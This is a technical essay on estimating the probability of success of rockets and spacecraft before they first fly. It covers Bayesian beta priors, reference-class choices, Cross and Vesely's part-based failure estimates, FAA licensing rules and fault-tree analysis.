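# Estimating the chance of success of engineered systems that have never operated

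## What a probability of success means before a system has operated

Engineers estimate the reliability of a new rocket, missile or spacecraft before its first use because someone has to decide whether to fly it, license it or put people on board. Reliability is the probability that a system does its job on one use, which here usually means one flight. Estimates for the same system can differ widely. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) collects figures for the Space Shuttle's risk of losing its crew. One early prediction was 1 in 10,000 per flight, while a NASA calculation made thirty years after the first flight put the risk on that flight at 1 in 12. The gap comes partly from disagreement about engineering and partly from the question itself, since a given vehicle makes its first flight only once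 and "success" can mean several things.

### One flight, one probability

Under the frequency interpretation, a probability is the share of successes in a long run of trials of the same kind, so a single flight has no probability of its own. In the comparison table in *Probability interpretations*, this limit applies only to the frequency interpretation. The other three listed there allow probabilities for single cases: classical (equal chances for symmetrical outcomes), degree of belief, and propensity (a tendency in the physical set-up itself).

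Engineers who want a frequency for one flight therefore use the frequency for a class of similar flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger, discusses such an estimate in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He reports a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman then narrowed the class by leaving out the early flights, which expose design errors, and thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable. He added that special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The estimate thus changes by a factor of four depending on the reference class, the set of past systems whose record one takes as evidence about the new one. Feynman had good reason to leave out the early flights for a mature booster, but they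 are the most relevant part of the record for a rocket that has never flown.

Another reading treats the probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about a single event. Everett and Dezfuli (2016) interpret their results this way in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*. The Falcon 9 had flown successfully 18 times and then failed on its 19th flight. They used that history, and some assumptions about how launchers improve, to estimate the reliability of the 20th flight at 93.8%. They then supposed that every flight from the 20th to well past the 100th would succeed. With those added successes, the same method gave a retrospective estimate of 98.1% for the 20th flight. Both estimates are for the same rocket, and they differ because the second uses more information.

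NASA's estimate of a 1 in 12 risk for the Shuttle's first flight belongs to this second kind. The flight returned safely, and analysts based the estimate on what they could infer about the vehicle's condition after three decades and two fatal accidents. In an interview carried by collectSPACE, the Shuttle programme manager John Shannon said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time".

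Degrees of belief can be checked. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of success to each of fifty maiden flights of different rockets should see about 45 of them succeed. This tests the forecaster over many systems, but a single success or explosion is very little evidence of whether 90% was a sensible number for that rocket.

A stated probability of success can also be a target, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. NASA officials wrote that the probability of mission success for a crewed vehicle is "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

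### Success at what

A launch can go wrong in several ways, each with its own probability. Loss of mission means the payload does not reach its intended destination in the intended condition. Loss of vehicle means the rocket or spacecraft is destroyed, and loss of crew means the people on board die. Benjamin and colleagues list these separately, along with harm to the public.

A reliability figure can depend heavily on which outcomes count as failures. Go, Lawrence and colleagues (2017), in *Mission Success of U.S. Launch Vehicle Flights from a Propulsion Stage-based Perspective*, reviewed 795 American orbital launches from 1980 to 2015 and found 52 with a launcher error serious enough to count as loss of mission. In 31 of these the payload never reached orbit, in 13 it reached the wrong orbit, and in 8 it reached the right orbit, but either not as planned or with damage from the launcher.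 Reliability is 93.5% if all 52 count as failures and 96.1% if only the 31 do, which makes the failure rate two fifths lower.

Columbia's 2003 flight was one of the eight that reached the right orbit, so a statistician who counted arrivals in orbit would score the launch as a success. But insulating foam had punctured the wing during ascent, and the vehicle broke up on its return, killing the crew.

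A rocket can fail without harming the public, for example by exploding over an empty ocean. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States, and its rules require an applicant to account for the probability of vehicle failure for each hazard and each phase of flight (Federal Register, 2025). The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, a draft circular on how to do this, distinguishes between conditional and observed probabilities of failure. A conditional probability assumes that all earlier phases succeeded, while an observed probability is calculated from the start of the operation. Suppose a rocket has two stages, and each fails 10% of the time when it operates. The second stage's conditional probability of failure is 10%, but its observed probability is 9%, because it never operates in the 10% of launches where the first stage fails. The rocket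 as a whole fails 19% of the time.

For the crew, a launcher failure is survivable if the capsule can get away. Everett and Dezfuli write the risk during ascent as a product:

P(loss of crew on ascent) = (1 − R)(1 − A)

R is the launcher's reliability, and A is the abort effectiveness, the probability that the crew survives if the launcher fails. With the estimated reliability of 93.8% for the Falcon 9's next flight and an abort effectiveness between 80% and 90%, the formula gives a risk of losing the crew of between 1 in 81 and 1 in 160. NASA's requirement for its commercial crew vehicles was 1 in 1,000. With A at 85%, meeting that requirement would take a launcher reliability of about 99.3%.

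The formula is sound, but A depends on the launcher as well as the escape system. Lawrence, Mathias and Gee (2014) explain in *A Failure Propagation Modeling Method for Launch Vehicle Safety Assessment* that survival depends on the kind of failure, the warning time before an explosion, and the severity of the blast and debris. A is therefore an average over the ways this particular launcher tends to fail.

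In an invented example, a launcher has an engine shutdown on 5% of flights, which 95% of crews survive, and an explosion on 1%, which 40% survive. The risk to the crew is 0.85%, and A is about 86%. If engineers then eliminate the shutdowns, R rises from 94% to 99%, but A drops to 40% because only explosions remain, and the risk falls only to 0.6%. An analyst who kept the old A would report a risk of 0.14%, about a quarter of the true figure.

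The same logic applies to longer chains of events. In *Reliability Allocation, Fault Tree Method*, Adams draws a NASA fault tree in which failure of propulsion or another critical system leads to loss of the mission, a failed abort then leads to loss of the vehicle, and a failed escape system then leads to loss of the crew. If two failures must both occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts their product to avoid counting the overlap twice. Simple multiplication works only if the second probability is calculated given that the first failure has happened, since an escape system that works in a calm test may do worse beside an exploding tank.

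### A prior, and what flights do to it

R is unknown, and before the first flight there are no results to estimate it from. The Bayesian approach represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over the values R could take, from 0 to 1. The distribution is called the prior before it takes the system's own results into account, and the posterior afterwards.

For trials that either succeed or fail, the usual prior is the beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a success probability R is proportional to R^(a−1) × (1 − R)^(b−1). The mean, m, is a/(a + b). Idaho National Laboratory gives the variance as m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), so for a given mean, a larger a + b makes the distribution narrower.

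Its appeal is that updating takes only addition. If every flight has the same reliability R, the probability of s successes and f failures is proportional to R^s × (1 − R)^f. Multiplying this by the prior gives another beta distribution, with a + s in place of a and b + f in place of b. The new mean is

(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

Analysts often describe a beta prior with parameters a and b as equivalent to a + b imaginary flights, a of them successful. Suppose two analysts both expect 90% reliability, but one uses a = 9 and b = 1 and the other uses a = 90 and b = 10. If the rocket fails on its first flight, the first analyst's estimate drops to 82%, while the second's drops only to 89%. Reporting only the original 90% would therefore leave out how much evidence it would take to change each analyst's mind.

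Treating a and b as counts of imaginary successful and failed flights describes the prior's weight in the average quite well, but describes its shape rather badly when a and b are small. The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems*, a reference work on reliability and maintainability, points to the case a = 1, b = 1. This is the uniform prior, on which every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Nobody who had watched one real flight succeed and another fail would conclude that.

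At zero flights, s and f are both 0 and the formula returns a/(a + b), the mean of the prior. This is 1/2 for the uniform prior and also for the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone with no strong information, which sets a and b to 0.5 each. The two agree because both are symmetrical about 1/2. The calculation uses no facts about any rocket, so the agreement is not evidence that a new rocket has an even chance of success. The two priors also represent different states of belief, since the middle 90% of the uniform prior runs from 0.05 to 0.95 and that of the Jeffreys prior from about 0.006 to 0.994.

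The uniform prior is also less neutral than it looks, because a prior that is uniform over R, the chance of completing one flight, is not uniform over the chance of completing two in a row. The rocket is more likely than not to complete two in a row only if R is above 0.707, which has a probability of just 29% under the uniform prior.

After n successes and no failures, the uniform prior gives the next flight a success probability of

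(n + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of success as 2/3 after one success with no failures, 11/12 after ten and 99/100 after ninety-eight. It improves on the observed success rate when data are scarce, because that rate is undefined before the first flight and jumps to 100% after a single success. The estimate rises faster with the Jeffreys prior, which gives 3/4 after one success and about 95% after ten.

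The posterior also contains more information than its mean. After ten straight successes, Laplace's rule gives the next flight an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. If R were known to be exactly 11/12, ten more independent flights would all succeed about 42% of the time. With the uniform prior, the probability of another ten successes in a row is 11/21, or about 52%. The second figure is higher because the analyst is unsure what R is, and if R is high, it is high for all ten flights.

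A prior can make the estimated chance of failure higher or lower than the observed frequency. *Using Bayesian Estimation to Quantify the Risks of Spaceflight* warns that simple frequencies can overstate the chance of failure when flights are few, and gives the period after Challenger as an example. Challenger was lost on the Shuttle's 25th flight, so the observed frequency was 1 in 25, or 4%. A uniform prior raises the estimate to 2 in 27, or 7.4%. An estimate below 4% requires a prior more favourable than the record, and a reason for holding that prior.

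### Confidence is not belief

Reliability engineers also speak of demonstrating a figure "with 90% confidence". The confidence level describes the procedure that produced the figure. If engineers applied that procedure repeatedly, the bound it produced would be correct at least 90% of the time. The 90% is not the probability or degree of belief that this particular system meets the bound.

The *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* works one example using both classical and Bayesian methods. Engineers test 15 hose seals and 7 fail. The classical calculation uses only these results and gives a lower 90% confidence limit of 0.34 on the seal's reliability. The Bayesian calculation starts from past experience, which suggested a 90% chance that the reliability lay between 0.6 and 0.9. A beta prior with a = 15 and b = 5 roughly matches this. Adding the 8 successes and 7 failures gives a posterior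 with a = 23 and b = 12, and so a 90% probability that the reliability exceeds 0.552.

The manual presents the higher figure as a way to shorten trials. But here the prior has the weight of 20 seals, compared with 15 real ones, almost half of which failed. With a uniform prior, the same data would support only about 37.5%, so most of the rise from 34% to 55.2% comes from the engineers' prior beliefs. The manual's own warnings apply to this case. It warns that wishful thinking tends to bias priors, and that with a strong, optimistic prior, a few early successes can "demonstrate" a reliability that the equipment does not have. It recommends recording the prior before the trials begin and not changing it afterwards.

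When a system has had no trials, the classical lower confidence limit on its probability of success is zero at every confidence level, which is correct but uninformative. The Bayesian method still gives an estimate, the prior, which is only as sound as the reasons for choosing it.

The terminology can be confusing because Everett and Dezfuli use "confidence level" to mean a posterior probability. When they write that a reliability of 99.3% lies at the "3% confidence level" of their forecast for the Falcon 9's next flight, they mean a 3% degree of belief that the reliability is at least 99.3%.

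### What can stand in for a record

Similar systems can provide reasons for choosing a prior. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, recommend using them, along with expert judgement, where testing is limited. For any launcher with fewer than two flights, the FAA starts from similar vehicles, which it defines as those developed and launched in similar circumstances. The difficulty, which Feynman raised, is that somebody has to decide what counts as similar.

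In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), analysts list the ways a system could fail, give each a probability and combine them. This uses knowledge of the system's actual design, which an estimate based only on other rockets' flight records does not. But Cross and Vesely observe in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launchers have failed on their early flights significantly more often than such assessments predicted, because the assessments typically model a mature vehicle from which testing and flight have already removed many of the faults.

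Growth curves model that change over time instead of assuming that R is the same on every flight. They use the history of earlier programmes to project how R will rise as engineers find and fix defects. A curve still needs a starting point, and Everett and Dezfuli gave the Falcon 9's initial reliability a uniform prior because they treated it as wholly unknown.

Test results are the closest substitute for a system's own operating record, because analysts can enter them in the beta formula as real successes and failures if the test resembles the flight. Estimating a low failure probability this way requires a very large number of tests. Tests of single subsystems tend to miss failures caused by interactions between subsystems, such as the foam strike on Columbia's wing. Benjamin and colleagues judge that testing the whole vehicle in flight conditions generally costs too much to repeat often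 enough.

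## Priors from the record of similar vehicles

By the end of 2019 the world had attempted 5,899 orbital launches, and 91.8% of them had succeeded. Yoo and Kim (2020), in *A Study on the Estimation of Launch Success Probability*, sorted these launches into 240 rocket families, of which 173 (72%) succeeded on their first flight. The success rate was 81% on second flights, 87% on fifth flights and 94% from the sixth onwards. Anyone who used 91.8% as the prior mean for a new rocket would therefore be judging it mostly by the records of mature ones.

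A prior for a first flight needs a narrower record. The analyst has to choose which flights to include and how quickly the new rocket's own results should outweigh the prior.

### Counting first and second flights

Cross and Vesely compiled such a record at NASA from launches between 1980 and 2017. According to their conference slides, the method came from work on Ares I-X, a NASA test rocket, and from a joint FAA, Air Force and NASA working group on launch site safety.

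The sample included only the first two flights of each new American rocket model, because first and second flights seemed to fail about equally often and using both made the sample larger. It also excluded developers with fewer than five successful launches. That left 151 flights, 15 of which failed, for a failure rate of 1 in 10, with 5th and 95th percentile bounds of 1 in 16 and 1 in 7. These bounds apply to the average rate across all these rockets, and a single rocket's rate can lie well outside them.

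A rocket with many engines has more ways to fail than one with few, so Cross and Vesely then split the record by type of part. For each type of part in a hypothetical two-stage rocket, they divided the number of failures on early flights by the number of parts flown. For example, two of 203 first-stage liquid engines had failed, or 0.985%. The chance that an engine failure ends the mission of a rocket with three such engines is therefore 1 − (1 − 0.00985)³, or 2.9%.

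| Part | Failures / number flown | Number on the rocket | Chance of failure, all parts new | Chance of failure, with credit for history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics (flight electronics and software) | 2 / 151 | 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| First-stage liquid engines | 2 / 203 | 3 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Solid-fuel motors | 1 / 161 | 2 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 / 148 | 2 | 4.0% | 0.5% |
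| Stage separation | 3 / 220 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Separation of the fairing (the payload's cover) | 3 / 149 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Thrust vector control (steering the exhaust) | 1 / 512 | 7 | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Whole rocket | | | 13.4% | 9.0% |

The rocket's chance of failure is one minus the product of its parts' success probabilities, because adding the parts' failure probabilities (14.2%) would double-count cases where more than one part fails. The result is above 1 in 10 because this rocket has more engines than the average rocket in the record.

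The extra detail makes each rate less certain. The 15 failures are spread over seven rows, so no rate in the table is based on more than three failures, and one more solid-motor failure would have doubled the rate in that row. The multiplication also assumes that parts fail independently, but Cross and Vesely list systemic errors, which can affect several parts at once, among the reasons new rockets fail.

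The last column gives credit for parts that have flown on other rockets, which in the example are the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and their steering units. Cross and Vesely treat each as if it had already made five clean flights on the new rocket, which lowers the total from 13.4% to 9.0%. Nearly three quarters of the improvement comes from the upper-stage engines. They justify this credit by the engine's record of one design-related failure followed by many successes. The new fairing, separation system, avionics and first-stage engines get no credit.

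Cross and Vesely allow up to ten flights' worth of credit for an assurance programme (the tests, inspections and reviews meant to catch defects) that finds and corrects every latent defect before launch. That credit would lower a first flight's failure probability from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 75. But nobody can know before the flight that a programme has found every defect, so the estimate can vary tenfold depending on how good the reviewers think the programme is.

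Cross and Vesely use the credit to blend the flight record with a PRA as well:

p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the PRA's estimate for a mature part, pₑ is the estimate from early flights, and f is the share of the early-flight risk that remains after credit. The value of f is 1 for the new fairing and 0.12 for the upper-stage engines. If p₀ were 0.1% and pₑ were 2% for an engine, an f of 0.12 would give a 0.33% chance of failure.

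### How quickly the prior gives way

Cross and Vesely also estimate how the failure probability falls if every flight succeeds. It starts at 13.4% and drops to 7.0% after one flight, 4.8% after two, 2.4% after five and 1.3% after ten. A beta prior with a = 0.947 and b = 0.147 reproduces all eleven of their figures, from zero flights to ten, to three decimal places. With that prior, the failure probability after n successes is

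0.147/(1.094 + n)

The prior thus has the weight of only about 1.1 imaginary flights. It puts about half of its probability on rockets that fail less than once in 100 flights, and about a tenth on rockets that fail more often than they succeed. An analyst who holds it thinks a new rocket is probably either nearly sound or badly flawed. The estimated risk of failure starts at 13%. One success roughly halves it by making a bad flaw less likely, and one failure raises it to 55% if nobody repairs the cause.

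The 55% is calculated from the fitted prior because Cross and Vesely's table covers only unbroken runs of success. Engineers normally look for the cause of a failure and fix it before flying again, so the chance of failure is probably below 55% for most second flights. But the list of new rockets in Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* includes three that failed on both of their first two flights: Delta III, the first version of Ariane 5 and Brazil's VLS. Athena 1 and a later Ariane 5 failed on the first flight and succeeded on the second.

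Yoo and Kim's counts allow a rough check on the assumption that nothing changes between flights. The failure rate fell from 28% on first flights to 19% on second flights. If the assumption held and every family flew at least twice, the two rates would be the same. The risk would fall for rockets that succeeded and rise for rockets that failed, but in the beta model these effects cancel exactly. Repairs probably explain part of the drop. Abandoned programmes may explain some of the rest, since 23 of the 240 families never flew again.

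A prior for a new rocket needs to reflect how much rockets differ from one another, as well as how often an average new rocket fails. Entering all 151 flights in the beta formula as if they were the new rocket's own is simpler, but it accounts only for uncertainty about the average, which the flights establish fairly precisely. Starting from a uniform prior, this method gives a = 137 and b = 16. The first estimate of the chance of failure is a sensible 10.5%, but ten successful flights lower it only to 9.8%.

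The table below shows the estimated probability of failure on the next flight under five priors, assuming no repairs.

| Prior | Before the first flight | After one success | After one failure | After ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to Cross and Vesely's figures | 13% | 7% | 55% | 1.3% |
| Yoo and Kim, fitted to 240 families | 19% | 9% | 61% | 1.6% |
| Australian formula for expendable rockets | 25% | 20% | 40% | 7.1% |
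| Uniform | 50% | 33% | 67% | 8.3% |
| All 151 flights pooled | 10.5% | 10.4% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

The Australian formula comes from the Australian Space Agency's *Flight Safety Code* (2019). Yoo and Kim show that it is equivalent to a beta prior with the weight of four flights, three of them successful. For reusable rockets, the prior has the same weight, but its expected success rate is 92% instead of 75%.

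### Comparing priors

For their own prior, Yoo and Kim calculated the success rate of each of the 240 families and chose the beta distribution with the same mean and variance (a = 0.749, b = 0.173). Its mean implies a failure probability of 19%, well below the 28% of first flights that failed. The estimate is lower because each family's success rate includes its later flights, when most of the early faults were gone. An analyst who applied this prior to a maiden flight would therefore be too optimistic.

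Yoo and Kim compared this prior with five others and found that it had the smallest error, at 9.2 percentage points. The uniform prior's error was 14.7 points, and two priors with the weight of eight to ten flights had errors above 21 points. But they measured error as the distance between the Bayesian estimate and the family's observed success rate. A prior with no weight would reproduce the observed rate exactly and have zero error, even for a rocket that had flown once. This measure therefore favours weak priors, so the ranking does not show which prior would best predict the next flight.

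As Yoo and Kim describe it, Seth Guikema and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's 2004 method starts from a uniform prior and updates it twice with the launch histories of existing launchers to produce a distribution for a new one. Yoo and Kim object that the method gives every new rocket the same distribution, because it ignores the rocket's own design and its similarity to particular predecessors.

Guikema later used simulation to compare five methods of estimating reliability from a small number of tests. A strong prior gave small errors that depended little on the number of tests. This appears to conflict with Yoo and Kim's result because the two studies used different measures of performance. In a simulation, the researcher sets the true reliability and can measure the error against it. A strong prior centred near that true value makes the estimate less sensitive to chance results in a few trials.

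A strong prior is dangerous if it is centred in the wrong place. In another paper, Guikema compared five ways of building a prior from data, including in cases where the old and new data had different averages. The maximum entropy method, which picks the most spread-out distribution consistent with the stated facts, gave relatively stable estimates in those cases. A new rocket is often such a case, since nobody knows beforehand whether it resembles the rockets in the record.

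Using a reliability calculated from the design as the prior mean carries the same danger. Yoo and Kim list a design reliability of 98.5% for the Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage, but a mission reliability of 87.5%, a figure that takes account of launch results.

### The American licensing rule

Regulators need some say in which flight records a company uses to estimate its vehicle's chance of failure. In the United States, section 450.131 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Safety Requirements*) sets the requirements. If a vehicle or stage has flown fewer than two times, the estimate must reflect the results of all previous flights by vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". Once it has flown at least twice, the estimate must account for all of its own flights in a statistically valid way. The rule doesn't prescribe a formula or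 define "similar circumstances".

The FAA's rule defines failure with public safety in mind. A rocket fails if it does not complete a phase of normal flight, or if something goes wrong that could bring it or its debris down outside the expected path, on this mission or a similar future one. The FAA gives the example of a rocket that underperforms badly but still reaches orbit because its payload is light. That counts as a failure because a heavier payload might have brought the rocket down. A satellite that reaches orbit but then does not work does not count as a rocket failure under this rule.

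In 2000 the FAA proposed a failure probability of 31% for each of a rocket's first 15 flights, 10% for each of the next 15, and the observed rate after that. Its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) was more flexible and based its estimates on the developer's experience. Between 1980 and 2002, new rockets failed in 8 of 11 early launches by developers who had never launched successfully, and in 5 of 18 by experienced developers.

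For a rocket's first two flights, the guide's baseline failure probability is the upper end of a 60% confidence interval around the failure rate of similar rockets. The baseline is about 86% for first-time developers, compared with an observed failure rate of 73%, and about 40% for experienced developers, compared with 28%. These estimates are deliberately high because overestimating the risk in a safety analysis protects people on the ground.

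From the third flight, the guide switches to reference values based only on the rocket's own results. The value is normally the midpoint of the 60% interval. If there have been no failures, it is half of the 80% upper limit. After two clean flights, the upper limit is the failure probability at which two successes in a row would happen only 20% of the time:

(1 − p)² = 0.2, so p = 0.55

Half of that is 0.28, the reference value for the third flight after two successes. The value is 0.50 after one success and one failure, and 0.72 after two failures.

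The switch discards the developer's class. If a first-time developer's rocket fails twice, its failure probability goes from a baseline of 86% to a reference value of 72%, so two failures make the rocket look safer. The FAA can adjust the values for circumstances such as poor quality control, which might correct this in practice. The guide also accepts a uniform prior from the third flight, but that ignores the developer's class too.

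The FAA's 2025 draft circular recommends that operators continue using the record of similar vehicles after a rocket's second flight, combining it with the rocket's own results by Bayesian updating. They may drop the class record only when the rocket has flown enough to show that it really differs from the class. The estimated failure probability should not normally be lower than the rocket's own observed failure rate, which limits how far a good class record can offset a bad flight record.

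The circular also gives a check to run after each failure. The operator counts the flights since the previous failure and compares that number with 1/(1.5 × P), where P is the failure probability predicted for the latest flight. If the number of flights is smaller, the operator should reconsider the method. In the FAA's example, a rocket fails on its 10th and 40th flights, and the predicted failure probability for the 40th is 8%. The gap of 30 flights exceeds the threshold of 8.3, so the operator need not reconsider the method.

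The FAA published the draft with a notice, *Probability of Failure* (2025), and took comments until 24 September 2025. It does not appear to have issued a final version. The rule itself may also change. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA proposed new requirements for flight abort and reentry, ahead of a broader licensing overhaul in 2027.

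### When a changed rocket is a new rocket

Rockets change often, so the licensing rule has to define when a vehicle's flight count starts again. The draft circular treats rockets of the same design as one vehicle. Small changes, such as a different joint or refined guidance software, do not restart the count. Most repairs after an accident do not restart it either, so the failure stays in the count even though engineers believe they have removed its cause. If there is good evidence that the repair works, the operator may give the failure less weight.

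A new or heavily modified stage, a different type of propulsion, or a new developer can make the old record irrelevant or reduce its weight. The FAA's examples include the change from Falcon 9 version 1.0 to version 1.1. Even a rocket made entirely of previously flown stages can count as new if those stages have never flown together.

Developers will want a new version of a vehicle to inherit a good record but not a bad one. The easiest way to discard past failures is to claim that a repaired vehicle is a new one, and treating repairs as ordinary development rules this out.

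### One rocket, several failure rates

An imaginary American company has launched a small rocket successfully six times and is now building a much larger one with a new engine. Different records give very different estimates of the chance that the larger rocket's first flight fails.

| Class | Flights counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New American models and variants by experienced developers, 1980–2017 (Cross and Vesely) | First and second | 15 of 151 | 10% |
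| All orbital families worldwide to 2019 (Yoo and Kim) | First | 67 of 240 | 28% |
| New rockets by experienced developers worldwide, 1980–2002 (FAA, guide) | First and second | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| New rockets by new operators (FAA, draft circular) | First and second | 19 of 67 | 28% |
| The high-risk group among those new operators (FAA, draft circular) | First and second | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| New rockets by first-time developers worldwide, 1980–2002 (FAA, guide) | First and second | 8 of 11 | 73% |

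With six successes, the company is experienced by the standards of both Cross and Vesely and the 2005 guide. Their classes for experienced developers give its rocket a 10% and a 28% chance of failure. But the draft circular says that experience should come from vehicles of similar scale and technology. The company might then count as a newcomer with a new engine, and an analyst could defend a figure near 70%. In another count, 5 of 19 first launches failed, or 26%, and a NASA manager once remarked that half of new rockets fail.

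Much of the difference between the 10% and 28% failure rates probably comes from what counts as a new rocket. Cross and Vesely include any model with a significant change, such as a different upper stage or arrangement of boosters. Their list has nine versions of Atlas V and nine of Delta IV, many of which shared most of their hardware with versions that had already flown. Suppose only a quarter of the 151 flights involved truly new rockets, and 28% of those failed. They would account for 10 or 11 of the 15 failures, and the failure rate for the variants would be about 4%. The overall rate of 10% would then be too low for a new design and too high for a variant.

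The developer's experience makes a large difference in the 2005 guide, but the sample is only 29 launches and the definition of experience is generous. A developer counted as experienced if its reference failure probability on an earlier rocket was 33% or less, and two flights without a failure were enough to meet that threshold. The period and countries covered also matter. Yoo and Kim's record goes back to 1957 and includes programmes such as the European rocket Europa, which failed on all four of its flights, while Cross and Vesely cover only American rockets since 1980.

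The method of development also affects the early record. Some developers fly early, expect failures and use them to find defects. Others, including most traditional US government programmes, try to remove defects before the first launch. The FAA notes that the first approach generally produces more failures on initial flights. A high failure rate under that approach partly reflects the choice to find defects in flight, and it is weak evidence of how reliable the rocket will be once it is mature.

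### The reference class problem

These classes conflict because any rocket belongs to many classes, each with its own failure rate, and the rates alone cannot show which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Each condition added to make a class more like the new rocket leaves fewer flights to count, until the class contains only the new rocket, which has none. The 2005 guide names five factors that could define similar circumstances: the vehicle's design, how the developer built and tested it, the team's experience, the operator's results with similar vehicles, and the country. Even if each factor had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and the guide had 29 launches to divide among them.

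The draft circular suggests a statistical test for deciding when a narrower class is justified. It divides the 67 early flights by new operators into high-risk, medium-risk and low-risk groups, according to whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. For each group, it plots the beta distribution obtained by updating a Jeffreys prior with the group's record. The distribution for the high-risk group, which had 10 failures in 14 flights, barely overlaps with the others. The medium-risk group failed slightly less often than the low-risk group, with 4 failures in 27 flights compared with 5 in 26. Their distributions overlap heavily, and the FAA concludes that separate classes for the two are not justified.

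The test filters out distinctions that make no difference, but it protects less against an analyst who tries many groupings and keeps the most striking one. With only 67 flights, some grouping will look significant by chance. The FAA therefore also asks for a logical reason for each criterion, and gives treating every fourth flight as a separate class as an example that lacks one. It lets the operator choose the significance threshold.

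Under the draft circular, an operator can give each past flight a weight between 0, for no similarity, and 1, for full equivalence, rather than include or exclude it entirely. In the beta formula, a failure with weight 0.2 adds 0.2 to b. For the imaginary company, suppose one analyst gives each of Cross and Vesely's 151 flights a weight of 0.05 and each of the 14 high-risk flights a weight of 0.2. The weighted failure rate is 27%. Another analyst gives every flight a weight of 0.1 and gets 15%. Both use the same flights and now disagree about weights instead of classes, which is some progress because they can see exactly where they differ and argue about it.

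Analysts can also choose a different class for each part of the flight. In the FAA's example, a winged vehicle returning from orbit may resemble a capsule while it undergoes the heaviest loads but not while it glides, so capsule flights belong only in the estimate for the heavy-load phase. Cross and Vesely's table of parts similarly lets analysts count some of an old engine's record when it is used on a new rocket.

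Hierarchical models use the data to set the weight of the prior. They assume that each rocket has its own reliability, drawn from a common distribution such as a beta distribution with unknown parameters a and b. The analyst estimates a and b from all the rockets' records together. The more the records differ beyond what chance would explain, the smaller a + b is, and the sooner a new rocket's own flights outweigh the class average in its estimate. Pooling all the flights amounts to assuming that every rocket has the same reliability.

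Yoo and Kim's method of fitting a beta distribution to observed success rates is a shortcut to the same end, but it makes the prior too weak. *Hierarchical models*, a set of teaching notes from the University of British Columbia, uses a table of launches in which the Antares 130 rocket has one flight and one failure. Its observed reliability is zero, but one failure doesn't show that it could never work. Rockets with one or two flights often score 0% or 100% by luck, so observed success rates vary more than the rockets' true reliabilities, and a prior fitted to them is too spread out. A full hierarchical model allows for this by giving short records less influence. The statistician Valen Johnson developed one for launchers when he reviewed a draft of the FAA's 2005 guide.

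A hierarchical model can also include features such as the developer's experience or a new engine, and estimate how much each one matters without dividing the data into ever smaller groups. It still assumes that the new rocket belongs to the same population as the old ones, and this assumption is weakest for the most novel designs. Cross and Vesely caution that new rockets, especially those with new technology, may fail in ways that no earlier rocket has. Past flights can suggest how often such unforeseen failures occur, but identifying the specific ones a new design is prone to requires analysing the design itself.

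## Calculated risk and the risks it leaves out

Analysts can do a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a vehicle's design years before its first flight, but the result may look more exact than it is. Two estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk, made in 1982 and 1983, differed by a factor of between 30 and 300.

### A small fault tree

Analysts usually begin with events that could start an accident, such as a fuel leak, and follow each one forward to its possible outcomes. In a fault tree, they start from the failure of a whole system and work back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. A cut set is a smallest combination of failures that is enough to make the system fail.

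*Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of NASA training slides by Siriwardana, works through an example system with a tank, a pump, two check valves and two parallel lines with two more valves each. The system fails if the tank, the pump or either check valve fails. It also fails if both lines are blocked, and one failed valve is enough to block a line.

| Cut sets | Number | Probability of each | Contribution, per million uses |
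|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| One valve on each line | 4 | 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 | 4 |
| A check valve | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 |
| Tank | 1 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Whole system | | | 16.1 |

Adding the cut set probabilities counts some cases twice, but the error is negligible when the probabilities are this small. The pump accounts for 62% of the risk, so it is the first thing to improve. A single line valve is a hundred times more likely to fail than the pump, but the second line makes most valve failures harmless.

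The calculation multiplies the valves' failure probabilities as if they were independent. Identical valves from one manufacturer, working in the same conditions, may well fail together. Suppose a bad batch of seals disables valves on both lines once in 20,000 uses. That adds 50 failures per million uses, raising the total to 66, about four times the original figure. Analysts try to include such common-cause failures, but launchers fly too rarely for analysts to measure how often these happen. According to Siriwardana, NASA takes the rates from nuclear industry data.

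Each part's failure probability is uncertain, and the slides suggest an error factor for each source of data. This is conventionally the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. The suggested factor is 3 for data from the same part on another launcher and 15 for an undocumented guess by a non-expert. Analysts normally use a lopsided distribution here, the lognormal, in which an error factor of 3 puts the mean at 1.25 times the median and an error factor of 15 puts it at almost four times. A poorly understood part should therefore add more to the calculated risk than a familiar one with the same median.

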